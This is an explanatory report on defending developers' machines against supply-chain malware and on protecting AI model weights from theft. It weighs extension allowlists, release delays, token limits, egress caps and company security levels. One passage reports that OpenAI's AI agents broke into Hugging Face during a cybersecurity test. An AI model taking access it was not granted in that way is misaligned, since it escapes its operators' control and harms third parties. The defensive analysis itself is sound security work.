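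A customer can also ask for a version of the cloud service that runs on its own network, such as the Kaspersky Private Security Network, which Kaspersky described in a 2015 paper that the Bureau cites. This can keep routine uploads inside the company, but the software still depends on the vendor for updates. A vendor that wanted to take files, or whose government ordered it to, could change the program, and the customer's settings would offer little protection.

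Company settings also apply only to computers the company manages. The NSA banned its analysts from using Kaspersky's antivirus at the agency, but Pho had taken copies of the files home.

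## Controls on developers' computers and what each would have stopped

The NSA couldn't enforce its ban on Kaspersky on an employee's home computer, but a company can restrict the software on the computers it manages. It can also limit what an engineer's account can open, so that malicious software can steal less. Researchers have measured how many past attacks a release-age delay would have stopped, but they looked at only ten. The evidence for most other controls consists of individual cases and reasoning about how the controls work.

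### Lists of approved extensions

VS Code has supported an allowlist of extensions since version 1.96. According to Microsoft's *Manage extensions in enterprise environments*, a company can approve a publisher, a single extension or particular versions of it. VS Code blocks all other extensions and disables any that are already installed. Administrators can send the list to company computers as a policy, which overrides engineers' own settings. Tenable's *1.2.1 (L2) Ensure 'AllowedExtensions' is configured*, a configuration check for companies, recommends doing so.

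A list of approved publishers would have let the poisoned version of Nx Console through, because it came from the genuine publisher's account. A list of approved versions would have blocked it, but VS Code doesn't accept version ranges, so somebody has to add each new version by hand. If a company approves 60 extensions and each has one release a month, it has about 60 versions a month to review. A reviewer who spends a minute on each would probably have missed the 2.8 kilobytes the attacker added.

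Microsoft warns that VS Code doesn't apply the list of allowed extensions at all if the policy contains a syntax error. Since the editor allows every extension by default, one such error could remove the protection from every computer that receives the policy. Administrators can run a diagnostic command to see which policies are in force. The list could also let through a malicious extension that an engineer installs from a file, because VS Code relies on the name declared inside the file, which could be that of an allowed extension.

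A company can also run its own marketplace and host copies of the public extensions it has chosen. A private marketplace requires a paid GitHub plan and doesn't work with VS Code Server, the version that runs on remote machines.

The extension list doesn't cover add-ons for AI assistants. In June GitHub (2026) released a preview of a setting that lets companies restrict plugins for its AI assistant, Copilot, to marketplaces they have named. Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies* describes a separate allowlist for MCP servers, the programs that connect assistants to outside tools.

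Chrome's policies can limit an extension while it is running, which VS Code's allowlist can't. Google's *Configure ExtensionSettings policy* explains that administrators can block extensions by name or by the permissions they request, such as access to cookies. They can also stop extensions from inserting scripts, reading cookies or altering requests on up to 100 websites. A company that applied this restriction to ChatGPT and its own code-hosting site could have protected its code there from the two sidebar extensions, even if employees had installed them.

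This would probably have done less against Cyberhaven's hijacked update, because customers would have had reason to exempt an extension they used to monitor such sites.

Chrome gives administrators less control over versions than VS Code does. They can set a minimum version, which would have let Cyberhaven's customers disable the malicious 24.10.4 once a clean version existed, but wouldn't have kept 24.10.4 out. To keep out new versions, they have to pin the extension, which holds it at one version. According to Google's *Pin Chrome app or extension updates*, this works only for extensions that the company installs for its users, and the first pin can only be to the latest version. A company that starts pinning after a malicious release therefore can't go back to the version before it. Google also warns that a forgotten pin can make an extension miss critical security updates.

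Strict lists of allowed extensions slow engineers down, and some will look for ways around them. *Managing extensions via Chrome Enterprise Core* describes a compromise in which the browser blocks all extensions by default but gives users a button to request one, though someone has to answer the requests.

### Why Workspace Trust doesn't restrain a malicious extension

Workspace Trust protects engineers from malicious projects by letting them read unfamiliar code without running it. When an engineer opens an unfamiliar folder, VS Code starts in Restricted Mode, which disables AI agents, the terminal and debugging. Restricted Mode also ignores project settings that could start a program and turns off extensions that haven't declared support for it.

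VS Code's Workspace Trust feature can't prevent a malicious extension from running code and ignoring Restricted Mode, according to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*. Microsoft's guide for extension authors, also titled *Workspace Trust*, explains that each extension declares for itself whether it supports the mode. If an extension claims full support, VS Code enables it as usual. An attacker who writes an extension, or controls its updates, can make that claim. Once the extension is running, it has the same permissions as the editor.

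Restricted Mode is usually off because engineers trust their own company's projects, which contain the code a thief wants. VS Code also trusts empty windows by default and automatically trusts some remote environments and containers.

Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) quotes Tyriar, a member of the VS Code team, who argued that the editor and its extensions must run a project's code to provide features such as autocomplete and testing. He said an engineer who trusts a malicious folder would be vulnerable even if VS Code turned off automatic tasks by default. That is a reasonable defence of the design, but engineers still have no equivalent of Restricted Mode for the extensions themselves.

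### Waiting before installing a new version

VS Code waits two hours by default before automatically updating an extension. Since version 1.125, which Microsoft released on 17 June 2026, users have been able to change this delay, and companies can set it by policy. In *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*, a post on Cursor's forum, the user jsimecek pointed out that VS Code had no such delay for extensions installed for the first time. The reply said that Cursor already had a setting for both updates and first-time installations. A delay on updates alone would not have stopped counterfeits such as the fake Moltbot assistant, which reached its victims as a new installation.

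Turning off VS Code's own updater does not stop extension updates, according to Microsoft's *Manage updates in enterprise environments*.

Package managers usually offer longer delays, but their settings are easy to get wrong. The version of pnpm used by the Nx contributor ignored the delay. According to JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*, a notice from a company that sells package storage, npm's delay is off by default and is set in days. pnpm's is set in minutes. An engineer who copied pnpm's figure for one day, 1,440, into npm's settings would get only packages almost four years old or older, while one who copied npm's figure of 1 into pnpm would wait only a minute. The University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely* recommends a three-day delay for npm and checking that the setting has taken effect.

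Many companies also use bots that propose package updates. A delay in the bot isn't enough by itself, because the package manager may still fetch brand-new versions of the other packages that an update depends on. Renovate's *Minimum Release Age*, the documentation for one such bot, therefore recommends setting the delay in the package manager as well. Setting the delay only in npm is just a nuisance, because the bot then proposes updates that npm refuses to install, as Akaike (2026) explains in *I set up dependabot to match npm's min-release-age*.

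The measured evidence on update delays comes from packages. InfoQ's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* (2026) cites research which found that a seven-day delay would have stopped eight out of ten supply-chain attacks. The sample is small and includes only attacks that somebody discovered. The result also doesn't show how well VS Code's two-hour delay would work. InfoQ gives a counterexample from WordPress, the website software, in which an attacker bought more than 30 plugins, added a backdoor and waited eight months before using it.

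A commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that malware would still be discovered if every company waited to install updates, because automated scanners, not users, find most malicious npm packages. Scanners examine a package when it appears, so they don't depend on anyone installing it. Another commenter suggested releasing each update to 5 per cent of users first, which would limit the damage from malware that can only be detected on real computers.

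### An 18-minute release and an urgent fix

The malicious version of Nx Console was available in Microsoft's marketplace from 12:30 to 12:48 on 18 May. A 24-hour delay on automatic installation would have kept computers from installing it automatically before it was withdrawn, and even a two-hour delay would have been long enough. Microsoft introduced its delay about two weeks after the attack.

The malicious Mistral packages were available for about three hours, so a two-hour delay on installing newly published packages would have been too short to stop them. A 24-hour delay would have stopped them, but only on computers whose package manager enforced it.

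Now suppose that the same company needs an urgent security fix, which the maker publishes at 12:30 on a Monday. Attackers start exploiting the flaw at 18:30 that day. With the 24-hour delay, the company's computers get the fix at 12:30 on Tuesday, after 18 hours of exposure to the attacks. If an administrator exempts the fix from the delay within an hour, the computers get it by 13:30 on Monday, at least five hours before the attacks begin.

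The exemption should cover only that version. Robert, who writes a technical blog, warns that permanently excluding a package removes the protection where it was needed. A company also needs to confirm with the maker that the fix is genuine, because attackers can describe a malicious release as an urgent security update.

### Install scripts and PackageGate

npm used to run a package's scripts automatically during installation, which is how the TanStack malware started. Version 12, which became generally available on 8 July 2026, according to Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, blocks the scripts of the packages a project depends on unless the project has approved them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that engineers can list the blocked scripts, then approve or deny each package.

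Some packages need scripts to compile part of their code for the computer they are on, so blocking scripts may keep these packages from working until an engineer approves them. If an attacker later hijacks an approved package, its scripts can run.

Blocking install scripts also doesn't help if the malware starts only when an engineer uses the package, as it did in the malicious version of Mistral's Python package. Python has its own package managers, so npm's setting wouldn't have applied to that package.

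In January 2026 the security firm Koi published six flaws that let packages get around such protections. Koi's *PackageGate* reports weaknesses in two measures that companies had been advised to take, and had adopted, after Shai-Hulud, an earlier npm worm. They were blocking install scripts and using a lockfile, which records the exact version and hash of every package so that later installations can detect a change. The flaws affected npm and three alternatives, pnpm, vlt and Bun, and together could defeat both measures.

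Several of the flaws involved Git dependencies, which are packages that a project fetches directly from a code repository instead of the registry. SecurityWeek reports that in npm, a settings file inside such a package could cause malicious code to run. In pnpm, the script block covered the step that builds packages but not the step that fetches them from Git. vlt had a flaw in how it unpacked archives.

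pnpm, vlt and Bun fixed their flaws. npm, which GitHub owns, closed Koi's report with the reply that the software "works as expected", according to *PackageGate Vulnerabilities Can Let Attackers Bypass Shai-Hulud Defenses*. But on 18 February, GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) acknowledged that Git dependencies could run code even with scripts turned off, and announced an option to refuse them. GitHub expected to make refusal the default in npm 12. In May, GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) added similar options for packages from local files, folders and web addresses. Each option allows either all packages of that type or none, so a project that needs one has to find another source for it or accept the whole category.

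The pnpm flaw may have contributed to the Nx attack. The vulnerability record, GCVE (2026), lists versions 10.0.0 to 10.25 as affected, and the Nx contributor's project used 10.14. The malware ran even though that version blocked dependencies' install scripts by default. The flaw would explain this if the malware came in through a Git dependency, but the project might instead have approved the script that started it.

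### Lists of approved programs

A company can also use an allowlist for whole programs. The operating system or a security product checks each program before it starts, usually by its hash or its maker's signature, and blocks it if it isn't on the list. This works well against a thief who installs a new program. For example, the fake Moltbot assistant installed ScreenConnect, a remote-support program. A company that didn't use remote-support software could have blocked it.

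An allowlist of approved programs does little against a malicious editor or browser extension, because the extension's code runs inside the editor or browser, which the company has approved. A malicious package may run in Node.js, which JavaScript engineers need for their work. An allowlist based on makers' signatures would also allow a poisoned update if the attacker had signed it with the genuine key. One based on hashes would block the update, but somebody would have to approve every legitimate update.

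Allowlists are also harder to apply to engineers than to other staff because engineers create new programs all day. A company can exempt the folders where they build code, but malware could then run from those folders too. These conclusions come from how allowlists work. None of the companies in the earlier cases has published a test of one.

### Limiting what a stolen credential can open

If malicious software runs, the damage depends largely on the engineer's access. Suppose a company has 4,000 repositories and an engineer needs 40 of them. Limiting the engineer's token to those 40, instead of all 4,000, would reduce the number of repositories a thief could copy with it by 99 per cent. The thief could still copy the 40, which may include the company's most valuable code. Engineers could also no longer search other teams' code for a solution or the cause of a fault, and somebody would have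 to handle requests for access.

Short-lived tokens give a thief less time. At CrowdSec, up to 11 days passed between the infection and the copying, so a one-day token would probably have expired by then. But the Nx attacker used a stolen token 50 seconds after the installation started, and the TanStack attacker published packages with a token designed to be short-lived. Early expiry also helps less if the malware can use the engineer's saved sign-in to request another token.

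A service can bind a token to the engineer's computer so that it won't work on any other. When the engineer signs in, a security chip in the computer creates a private key that never leaves the chip. The service then accepts the token only with a fresh signature from that key. Malware on the engineer's computer can still use the token, but only while that computer is infected and switched on, and the requests come from a machine that the company can monitor. The service and every tool that uses the token have to support the binding, and many command-line tools are designed for tokens that can be copied.

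Hardware-confirmed sign-in requires the engineer to touch a security key or confirm on a trusted device. The key's response works only for the genuine site, so a fake sign-in page can't reuse it. This protects the sign-in but not the token the site issues afterwards, and none of the thieves who stole tokens from engineers' computers needed to sign in. At Cyberhaven, the employee approved the attacker's application and was not asked for a second factor.

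A company can get more protection from the hardware by requiring a touch each time an engineer uses an SSH key to reach the code store. A thief using the engineer's key to clone CrowdSec's 170 repositories would have needed many touches from the engineer, who would presumably have noticed. An engineer who pushes or pulls code 30 times a day would have to touch the key 30 times, so some companies require a touch only once every few hours.

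Gooding reports that npm is also phasing out the most sensitive uses of publishing tokens that bypass two-factor sign-in. Automated releases have no one present to touch a security key, so projects need an alternative such as trusted publishing, in which a build service obtains a short-lived token for each release. Robert points out that trusted publishing works only with the large build platforms and makes npm's security depend on them.

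Keeping secrets in a password manager instead of on disk, as Nx now wants its engineers to do, makes the secrets harder to collect. Engineers have to lock the manager after use so that malware can't read from an open session. Even then, malware can take a secret from the memory of a program that is using it.

Secrets also end up in code. MeriTalk reports that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, kept passwords and keys to a government cloud in a public repository on a personal GitHub account. CISA found no evidence that anyone had used them outside its systems. In a review published on 9 July 2026, it recommended removing secrets from repositories, replacing credentials regularly and monitoring development environments as closely as live systems. CISA had no response plan for this kind of leak and had to write one during the incident.

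### Working on a remote machine

Some companies keep all code off laptops. The engineer's editor connects to a temporary machine in the company's cloud, and that machine holds one project and its credentials. A malicious package installed there can't search the laptop for SSH keys or find clones of other projects, and the company can delete the machine at the end of the day.

The separation isn't complete. According to Microsoft's policy documentation, an attacker could steal the user's keys from GitHub Codespaces and development containers, two common forms of this arrangement, because the keys are forwarded into them. The isolation offers little protection unless the company limits those keys. Some of the editor's extensions also still run on the laptop, and those on the remote machine can read the project there.

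Remote machines cost money and depend on a good network connection. They also conflict with another control, Microsoft's private marketplace, which doesn't support VS Code Server. No published comparison shows how much code theft remote machines prevent.

### Mass copying and former employees

A company can look for theft in its code store's logs. Most engineers clone only a few repositories a day, so an alert that triggers when an account clones 50 in an hour should rarely disturb them. At ten seconds per repository, a thief would need about 28 minutes to copy CrowdSec's 170 repositories and would trigger the alert after a little over eight minutes. If the system automatically suspended the account at that point, the thief would not get the remaining 120 or so. If it only sent an email that somebody read half an hour later, the thief would already have copied everything.

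A new employee setting up a computer can also trigger an alert on the number of repositories cloned. Build systems clone so many repositories that they need a separate limit, and a thief who copied slowly could stay under any limit. The logs are useful only if the intruder can't delete them. The Nx attacker deleted the records of automated runs from GitHub, so a company should send copies of its logs to a separate system as they are written.

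Removing a former employee's access is cheap by comparison and would have stopped the theft from CrowdSec, but it doesn't delete code already on that person's own computer. A company that lets people work on personal machines has to take their word that they erased it, which is another reason to keep the code on remote machines.

### Why replacing tokens may not end an intruder's access

In November 2026 an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to plant malware in other people's automated jobs. The security firm Aikido found the campaign and named it wfx-loot. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos*, the attacker began on 10 November and used 4,837 compromised accounts to propose changes in 61,764 repositories. The malware ran and sent out secrets in more than 1,800 of them, or about 3 per cent. About one in six of the proposed changes went to repositories that the account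 didn't own but could access as a collaborator or organisation member.

The proposed change tested whether the stolen token could write to the repository. If it could, the attacker added a script of about 1,500 lines to an automated job. The script collected the job's secrets, cloud credentials and tokens for AI services. Within a minute the attacker reversed this change and deleted the record of the run, often leaving only a gap in the run numbers. The script also forged automated test results to get past GitHub's protection for important branches, so a rule requiring code to pass its tests before it is accepted might not have stopped the attack.

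The script then used the stolen cloud credentials to change who could sign in. On Amazon's cloud, a company can create a role, a set of permissions that approved identities can use temporarily. A trust policy lists those identities. The script rewrote the policy to accept any Amazon cloud account, so the attacker could use the role from their own account. The attacker would keep this access even if the victim replaced all its passwords and keys.

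Microsoft's Azure lets automated jobs sign in without a stored password. It accepts the short-lived token that GitHub gives each job if the company has registered the job's repository as trusted. The attacker's script added such a registration to the victim's applications, so jobs in the compromised repository could sign in to Azure even after the victim had replaced every token. To end that access, the victim would have to find the registration and delete it.

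The script also created new long-lived keys for Amazon's cloud. A company that replaced only the keys it already knew about would miss them.

After this kind of theft, a company has to check what the intruder changed as well as replace what the intruder took. It has to check the roles, trust policies, registered repositories and keys in every cloud account that the affected jobs could reach, which is much easier with a record from before the attack to compare them with. Aikido also warns that not finding wfx-loot's usual traces proves little, because the malware sent data directly to the attacker's servers.

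Accounts hit by GhostAction, a similar campaign in October, were significantly more likely to be hit by wfx-loot. Aikido thinks different people ran the two campaigns. The overlap could mean that some victims never fully recovered from the first attack, or that both attackers bought credentials from the same source.

### The controls set against the cases

In the table, "prevented", "limited" and "no effect" describe what each control would probably have done if it had been working on the affected computers. This assumption favours the controls, since OpenAI had a release-age delay that hadn't yet reached the two infected devices. "Not known" means that the published facts aren't enough to tell. The table omits the NSA case because none of these controls would have covered Pho's home computer, where the relevant setting was the antivirus program's sample submission.

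| Control | Two AI assistants | TanStack at OpenAI and CrowdSec | Nx Console at GitHub | Altered Claude Code | Cyberhaven's update | Trivy at Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension allowlist with approved versions | Prevented, unless the company had approved them | No effect: packages aren't extensions | Prevented: the new version wouldn't be listed | Not known: the altered file kept its genuine name and version | Not known: customers might have been able to pin the old version | No effect: Trivy isn't an extension |
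| 24-hour release-age delay | No effect: they were available for much longer | Prevented: researchers raised the alarm in about 20 minutes | Prevented: withdrawn after 18 minutes | Not known: the file changed without a new release | Not known: Chrome's extension policy lists no such delay | No effect: attackers altered old versions |
| Blocked install scripts | No effect: the editor ran the code | Prevented, if the block had no gaps | No effect: the editor ran the code | No effect: the editor ran the code | No effect: the browser ran the code | No effect: the code ran during a scan |
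| Program allowlist | No effect: the editor was approved | Not known: it depends on which program ran the malware | Not known: it depends on which program ran the malware | No effect: the editor was approved | No effect: the browser was approved | No effect: the scan was approved |
| Workspace Trust | No effect: engineers trust their own projects | No effect: the malware ran outside the editor | No effect: the extension could ignore it | No effect: the extension could ignore it | No effect: Chrome doesn't use it | No effect: build servers don't use it |
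| Fewer repositories per engineer | Limited: less code to open | Limited: fewer than 170 to copy at CrowdSec | Not known: GitHub hasn't said which credential the thief used | Not known: no victim has reported stolen code | No effect: the target was Facebook accounts | Limited: each credential would open less |
| Short-lived tokens bound to a device | No effect: the copying needed no token | Limited: CrowdSec's token would have expired or failed elsewhere | Not known: the copying may have run on the employee's computer | Limited: an intruder would find fewer tokens to reuse | No effect: Facebook issued the tokens | Limited: stolen cloud keys would have expired |
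| Hardware-confirmed sign-in | No effect: no sign-in took place | No effect: the tokens already existed | Not known: GitHub hasn't said which credential the thief used | No effect: the extension needed no sign-in | No effect: the employee approved an application instead | No effect: the stolen keys needed no sign-in |
| Secrets kept off disk | Limited: fewer passwords in project files | Limited: the malware would need an open session | Limited: the malware would need an open session | Limited: an intruder would find fewer secrets | No effect: the code read the browser's session | Limited: the malware also read memory |
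| Isolated remote environment | No effect: they could copy files opened there | Limited: only that machine's credentials | Limited: only that machine's credentials | Not known: it depends where the extension ran | No effect: the browser stayed on the laptop | No effect: build servers were already separate |
| Alert on mass cloning | No effect: they cloned nothing | Limited at CrowdSec, no effect at OpenAI | Limited: about 3,800 copied | No effect: no cloning reported | No effect: no cloning reported | Limited: more than 300 copied |
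| Prompt removal of leavers' access | No effect: no leaver involved | Prevented at CrowdSec, no effect at OpenAI | No effect: no leaver reported | No effect: no leaver reported | No effect: no leaver reported | No effect: no leaver reported |

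## Why model weights are harder to steal from a laptop than code

Engineers work with code all day, so even a company with strict controls risks losing some of it when malware reaches a laptop. Few engineers need a copy of a large model's weights, and the files are enormous. An AI company can keep the weights in a data centre, let staff use them there and limit how fast data leaves.

### The model files an engineer handles

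An engineer at an AI company may have several kinds of model-related files on a laptop. One is a checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights that the training program saves so it can resume after a fault.

| File | What it contains | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The program that produces weights from data | Train a similar model, given enough chips and data |
| Inference code | The program that runs a finished model | Run stolen weights, or run other models more cheaply |
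| Settings | The model's size, its mix of training data and how fast it learns at each stage | Skip many of the experiments behind those choices |
| Evaluation sets | Questions and answers for testing models | Learn what the company is working on, or inflate another model's scores |
| Small checkpoints | Weights of a small or partly trained model | Run or study that model |
| Storage keys | Credentials for the place that holds the full weights | Copy the full weights, if no other control prevents it |

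The storage keys matter most if they work by themselves, because a thief could then open the company's most valuable files with a few dozen characters. Training code and its settings usually come next, because they record what the company learned from its experiments, such as how to spread training across thousands of chips and which mixtures of data gave poor results.

A rival with its own chips could use this knowledge without seeing the weights. If one technique cut the computing a model needs by 20 per cent, a rival planning a $100 million training run would save $20 million, and could use the technique again for its next model. A thief without chips or data would get much less from the code.

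RAND, an American research organisation, calls this kind of know-how "algorithmic insights". Companies can keep weights in one place, but the insights are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' expertise, so they are much harder to contain.

Full weights don't belong on a laptop, which couldn't run a very large model anyway. But according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, researchers at AI companies sometimes still have weights on their own machines. The speaker expects companies to increasingly keep weights only in data centres. He or she doesn't name a company, and the weights may be from small models. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up only 14 gigabytes.

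### Five gigabytes of code and a terabyte of weights

Suppose a company has 5 gigabytes of code, the amount TeamPCP claimed to have taken from Mistral, and the company's largest model has 1.05 trillion parameters at one byte each, or 1,050 gigabytes. Suppose also that a thief has full, uninterrupted use of a 100-megabit-per-second connection, which carries 12.5 megabytes a second.

Suppose the company sets an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a network or system in a given time. The limit is 10 gigabytes a day in total, and the thief somehow uses all of it.

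| What the thief copies | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5 GB | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 12 hours |
| Small checkpoint | 14 GB | About 19 minutes | About 34 hours |
| Full weights | 1,050 GB | 23 hours 20 minutes | 105 days |

The limit slows all copying by a factor of about 108, but it protects the weights far better than the code because the weights take long enough to copy that the company has time to notice. A thief who starts copying the code at 8 pm has all of it by 8 am. To get the weights, the thief has to use the full allowance every day for more than three months without being noticed. Taking only 1 gigabyte a day would be less conspicuous, but the code would then take five days and the weights almost three years.

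The thief may also want only part of the code. A 50-megabyte training program would take four seconds to copy without the limit and about seven minutes with it.

Engineers can often shrink a model to half a byte per parameter with some loss of quality, which would cut the 105 days to about 53. The limit has to apply to the total data leaving by all routes. If each of 100 machines had its own allowance of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who controlled them all could take the weights in just over a day.

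Ordinary traffic makes it hard to set a low limit on outgoing data. A service that sends 100 million answers of 4 kilobytes each sends out 400 gigabytes a day. A single limit high enough for that traffic would also let the weights out in under three days. The company therefore needs a separate route for answers, with checks that the data sent through it is really text.

In practice, code would probably get even less protection than the table suggests. An egress limit around the weights doesn't cover code that engineers have already cloned to their laptops, or code hosted on an outside service such as GitHub.

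### From a stolen credential to the weights

A thief can use a cloud key stolen from a laptop to copy the weights directly from the company's cloud. Suppose malware like that in the TanStack packages copies an engineer's key. The thief signs in from another computer, finds the storage area that holds the checkpoints and copies them to a different cloud account. The weights never pass through the laptop or the office network.

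Cloud servers also tend to have faster connections. At 10 gigabits a second, 100 times the speed in the example, copying the full weights takes 14 minutes.

If the first key doesn't open that storage area, the thief can look for one that does, perhaps in the company's private code. A thief who can change the training program could also add code that reads the weights when the program next runs. A malicious package inside the program could do the same without any of the engineer's credentials.

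Encrypting the weights protects them from a thief who has only a storage key, because the copied files are unreadable. It doesn't help if the stolen account can also request the decryption key. In an older post about secure infrastructure, OpenAI described confidential computing as a promising way to protect weights. Confidential computing decrypts data only inside a protected part of a chip, so a program elsewhere on the machine can't read it directly.

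### Anthropic's two-person approval and egress limits

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes several measures that would interrupt this path. The company's AI Safety Levels are sets of precautions that become stricter as models become more dangerous. In May 2025 it applied level 3 to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological, chemical or similar weapons. It hadn't determined that the model needed this level. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's filters and monitoring.

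Anthropic considered six routes of attack, including infected employee laptops and tampered development tools. To reach the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who had copied only the employee's cloud key therefore could not open the weights.

Malware on the laptop could still wait until the employee had permission and then use the open session. If the permission lasted four hours, a thief with a connection of 100 megabits a second could copy 180 gigabytes, about a sixth of the model in the example. A thief with a fast cloud connection could copy all of it in that time. Anthropic doesn't disclose how long permissions last.

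An egress limit, which restricts how much data can leave a system, helps because it applies whichever account the thief uses. Anthropic limits the flow of data out of the secure environments where it keeps weights, and can block suspicious traffic if it detects unusual volumes. It wants the limits low enough that copying the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of its systems. Anthropic also found that it had to learn how data was leaving its network to set the limits, which helped it detect attacks.

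In May 2025 Anthropic called these limits "preliminary". It gave no figure, so outsiders can't tell how close it was to its goal. It said it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

Anthropic also has a program allowlist, but it claims only that the allowlist and its monitoring software block "less sophisticated malware" on employees' devices. For sensitive repositories, it requires signed commits and extra reviews of some changes, which makes it harder for a thief with one engineer's token to add code that runs alongside the weights.

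### Who the protections are supposed to stop

Level 3 covers criminals, corporate spies and broad, untargeted attacks by states. It doesn't cover state programmes that single out Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups that Anthropic thinks have comparable resources and skills.

Level 3 also excludes what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders. The term depends on access, not skill, and covers people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. A criminal who infects an insider's laptop appears to be within the scope of level 3, but an insider who deliberately steals the weights is not. Both would use the same account, so the company would find it harder to tell them apart during an attack than the definition suggests.

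The weights also exist outside Anthropic, because cloud partners run its models for customers. Anthropic requires these partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including access approval and code review by more than one person. Its list of required controls doesn't mention egress limits, though the list may not be complete.

### Separate research environments at OpenAI

OpenAI tightened its research environments in August 2026 mainly because of its own models' hacking abilities. Its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. The company promised stronger encryption and protection for weights, and isolated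 test environments.

The same isolation would hinder a human thief. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes sandboxes for jobs that run untrusted code and stricter separation of high-risk jobs from the internet. OpenAI designed the network so that compromising one job or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. If a poisoned package got into a research job and read the weights, the attacker would still need a second weakness to send them out.

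OpenAI also began reducing standing privileges, the permissions that accounts keep even when nobody is using them. These are the easiest permissions to exploit with a stolen credential.

OpenAI reported that isolation caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August a significant number of jobs were still on hold because they didn't meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, confirms that the company added encryption and access controls for Astra's checkpoints.

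OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists more general protections. The company encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and requires approval by more than one person. It also limits how fast people can access model parameters and restricts outgoing connections by default when it runs a model.

These measures protect code less, because engineers usually write it outside the isolated environment, on computers like the two at OpenAI that the TanStack malware infected.

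### RAND's security levels

Much of the vocabulary for comparing protections comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

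The RAND report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop. At level 1 a company can resist only amateurs, and at level 2 professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 covers organised criminals and insiders, level 4 the standard operations of leading state agencies, and level 5 a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Anthropic's level 3 differs from RAND's, for example by excluding some insiders.

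Later work has extended the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn level 5 into requirements for AI data centres. RAND's framework for algorithmic insights adds five levels for protecting know-how, each matched to a grade of attacker, but doesn't recommend which level companies should adopt.

### Google DeepMind's use of the levels

Google DeepMind uses the RAND scale to decide how much protection a model needs. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, adopts the goals of the levels but not the specific measures that the RAND report lists. Two companies could therefore claim the same level with quite different controls.

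Google recommends an intermediate level, 2+, for models that could contribute to severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It is RAND's level 2 plus protections against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks and a 24-hour response team. Level 3 applies to models that have substantially sped up AI development, and may include measures to stop one person from getting access alone. Google recommends level 4, which may include isolating the weights, for models that could fully automate the work of any of its teams improving AI.

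Google acknowledges that states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but recommends only security level 2+ for it. It argues that defenders could adapt if the model leaked and that stronger security would slow innovation too much. The concern about innovation is reasonable, but level 2+ is designed mainly to stop insiders and non-state attackers.

The levels are also not firm requirements, because Google can go ahead at a lower one if it judges its security adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models to the same degree. It argues that strict security has limited value unless the whole industry adopts it. But if every company reasoned this way, each could use the others' weak protections to justify its own.

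### What outsiders have checked

Outside firms audited Anthropic's initial design for its level 3 controls and suggested important improvements. The company has also passed audits for certifications including SOC 2 Type 2, which tests whether a company's chosen controls worked over a period, and ISO 27001, which covers how it manages security risks. Neither certification shows that a skilled thief couldn't copy the weights.

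Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, come closer to testing that. Anthropic uses them but included none of their results in its 2025 account. It also acknowledged there that it still had "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls to resolve, but didn't say how many or whether any affected the weights.

In 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a larger role in reviewing its safety claims. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, provides for external review of the company's Risk Reports. In April, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request such reviews. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval. Reviewers can examine what Anthropic reports about its protections, which is different from testing those protections by trying to steal the weights.

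Anthropic has also published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models among its priorities. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, one of the roadmap's goals was to start ambitious research projects aimed at unprecedented security. Anthropic reported on 2 April that it had started these projects and set more detailed goals, but starting research doesn't yet protect any weights.

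OpenAI lists SOC 2 Type II audits, ISO 27001 certification and penetration tests, but also gives no detailed results. Gray Swan, an outside firm, tested how well Astra resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, but that test doesn't show whether someone could copy the model's weights. Google says its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing and other assessments. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, welcomes the new level 2+ but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

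The three companies' documents don't give their egress limits or the size of their largest models' weights, so outsiders can't calculate how many days a thief would need to copy the weights.
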